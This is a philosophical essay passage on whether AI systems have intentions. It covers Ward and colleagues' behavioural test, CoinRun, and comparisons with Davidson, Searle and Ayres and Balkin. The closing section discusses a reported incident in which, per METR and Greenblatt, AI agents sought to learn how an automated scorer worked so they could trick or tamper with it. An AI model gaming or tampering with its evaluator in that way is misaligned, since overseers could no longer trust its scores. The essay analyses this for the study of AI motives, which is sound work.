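The original CoinRun experiment left partly open whether the first agent intended to get the coin. Under the test, it didn't, at least not as a sufficient reason for running to the end. The test also gives sensible results for alarm clocks. An ordinary alarm doesn't intend to wake the sleeper, because it rings even if she is already up, whereas a clock with a sensor under the mattress would stay quiet in that case.

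A thermostat also passes the behavioural test, since it leaves the furnace off if something else has warmed the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that the better we can model a system as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to call the result an intention.

The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated a French text that gave instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Much more likely, his remark drew attention to what the text was about. To guarantee an outcome for a language model, an experimenter usually has to tell it something, and that information can change its response for other reasons.

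The definition also doesn't solve Davidson's problem of the climber. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to kill his uncle when, out of nervousness, he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. They can say that Louis didn't intend this death because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But the climber knows whom he is holding. To exclude his case, we first have to say that he didn't choose to let go, and the definition leaves choosing undefined.

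Ward and colleagues' definition answers Ayres and Balkin by showing that we can investigate a machine's reasons without pretending that it is human. Ayres and Balkin could accept every verdict in the table and still reply that machines don't have intentions "in the way that humans do". The two proposals also differ on side effects. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. On their definition, he didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. If Bob were an AI program, Ayres and Balkin would presume that he did intend it, since it was foreseeable. Alice needs a new car whether or not Bob intended to destroy hers, so their presumption seems more useful for deciding who pays. Ward and colleagues' definition is better for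 predicting what a system will do next, because it identifies the results that the system would change its behaviour to get.

### A motive in an incident report

Investigators have begun to ascribe motives to AI systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated a security incident involving AI agents. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had most often taken part to learn how an automated scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that he and the other investigators took the agents' reasons from their written reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that such investigations should examine what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment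 produced those motives.

The finding is true only if the agents' conduct had a success condition, so that an agent that learned nothing about the scorer would have failed at what it was doing. That aim must also be why the agents took part, because "in order to" explains why they acted. Davidson distinguished having a reason from acting on it. An agent might have written that it wanted to understand the scorer, and then joined in because other agents were doing so.

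Written reasoning is therefore evidence for the motive, and the evidence is stronger if the reasoning guided what the agents did. Ward and colleagues' test suggests checking whether similar agents would still take part if they already knew how the scorer worked and everything else stayed the same. If most of them would not, METR's description would be right in a fairly demanding sense, because it would identify what the agents were adjusting their behaviour to achieve.

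The description can be true even if nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to behave this way, so the AI Act's concept of "intended purpose" doesn't help interpret it. Nor does it require that learning about the scorer helped keep the agents in existence, or that they felt curious. Searle would still call the motive "as-if". He could accept that the agents would have stopped once they knew the answer, and deny only that this amounts to wanting to know.

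The finding also doesn't necessarily identify the agents' ultimate goal. According to Greenblatt, they wanted to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it, so the learning was a means to something else. An agent seeking a high score and an agent seeking to have its task marked complete could both have had that motive, much as an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the end of the level would both have run to the right.
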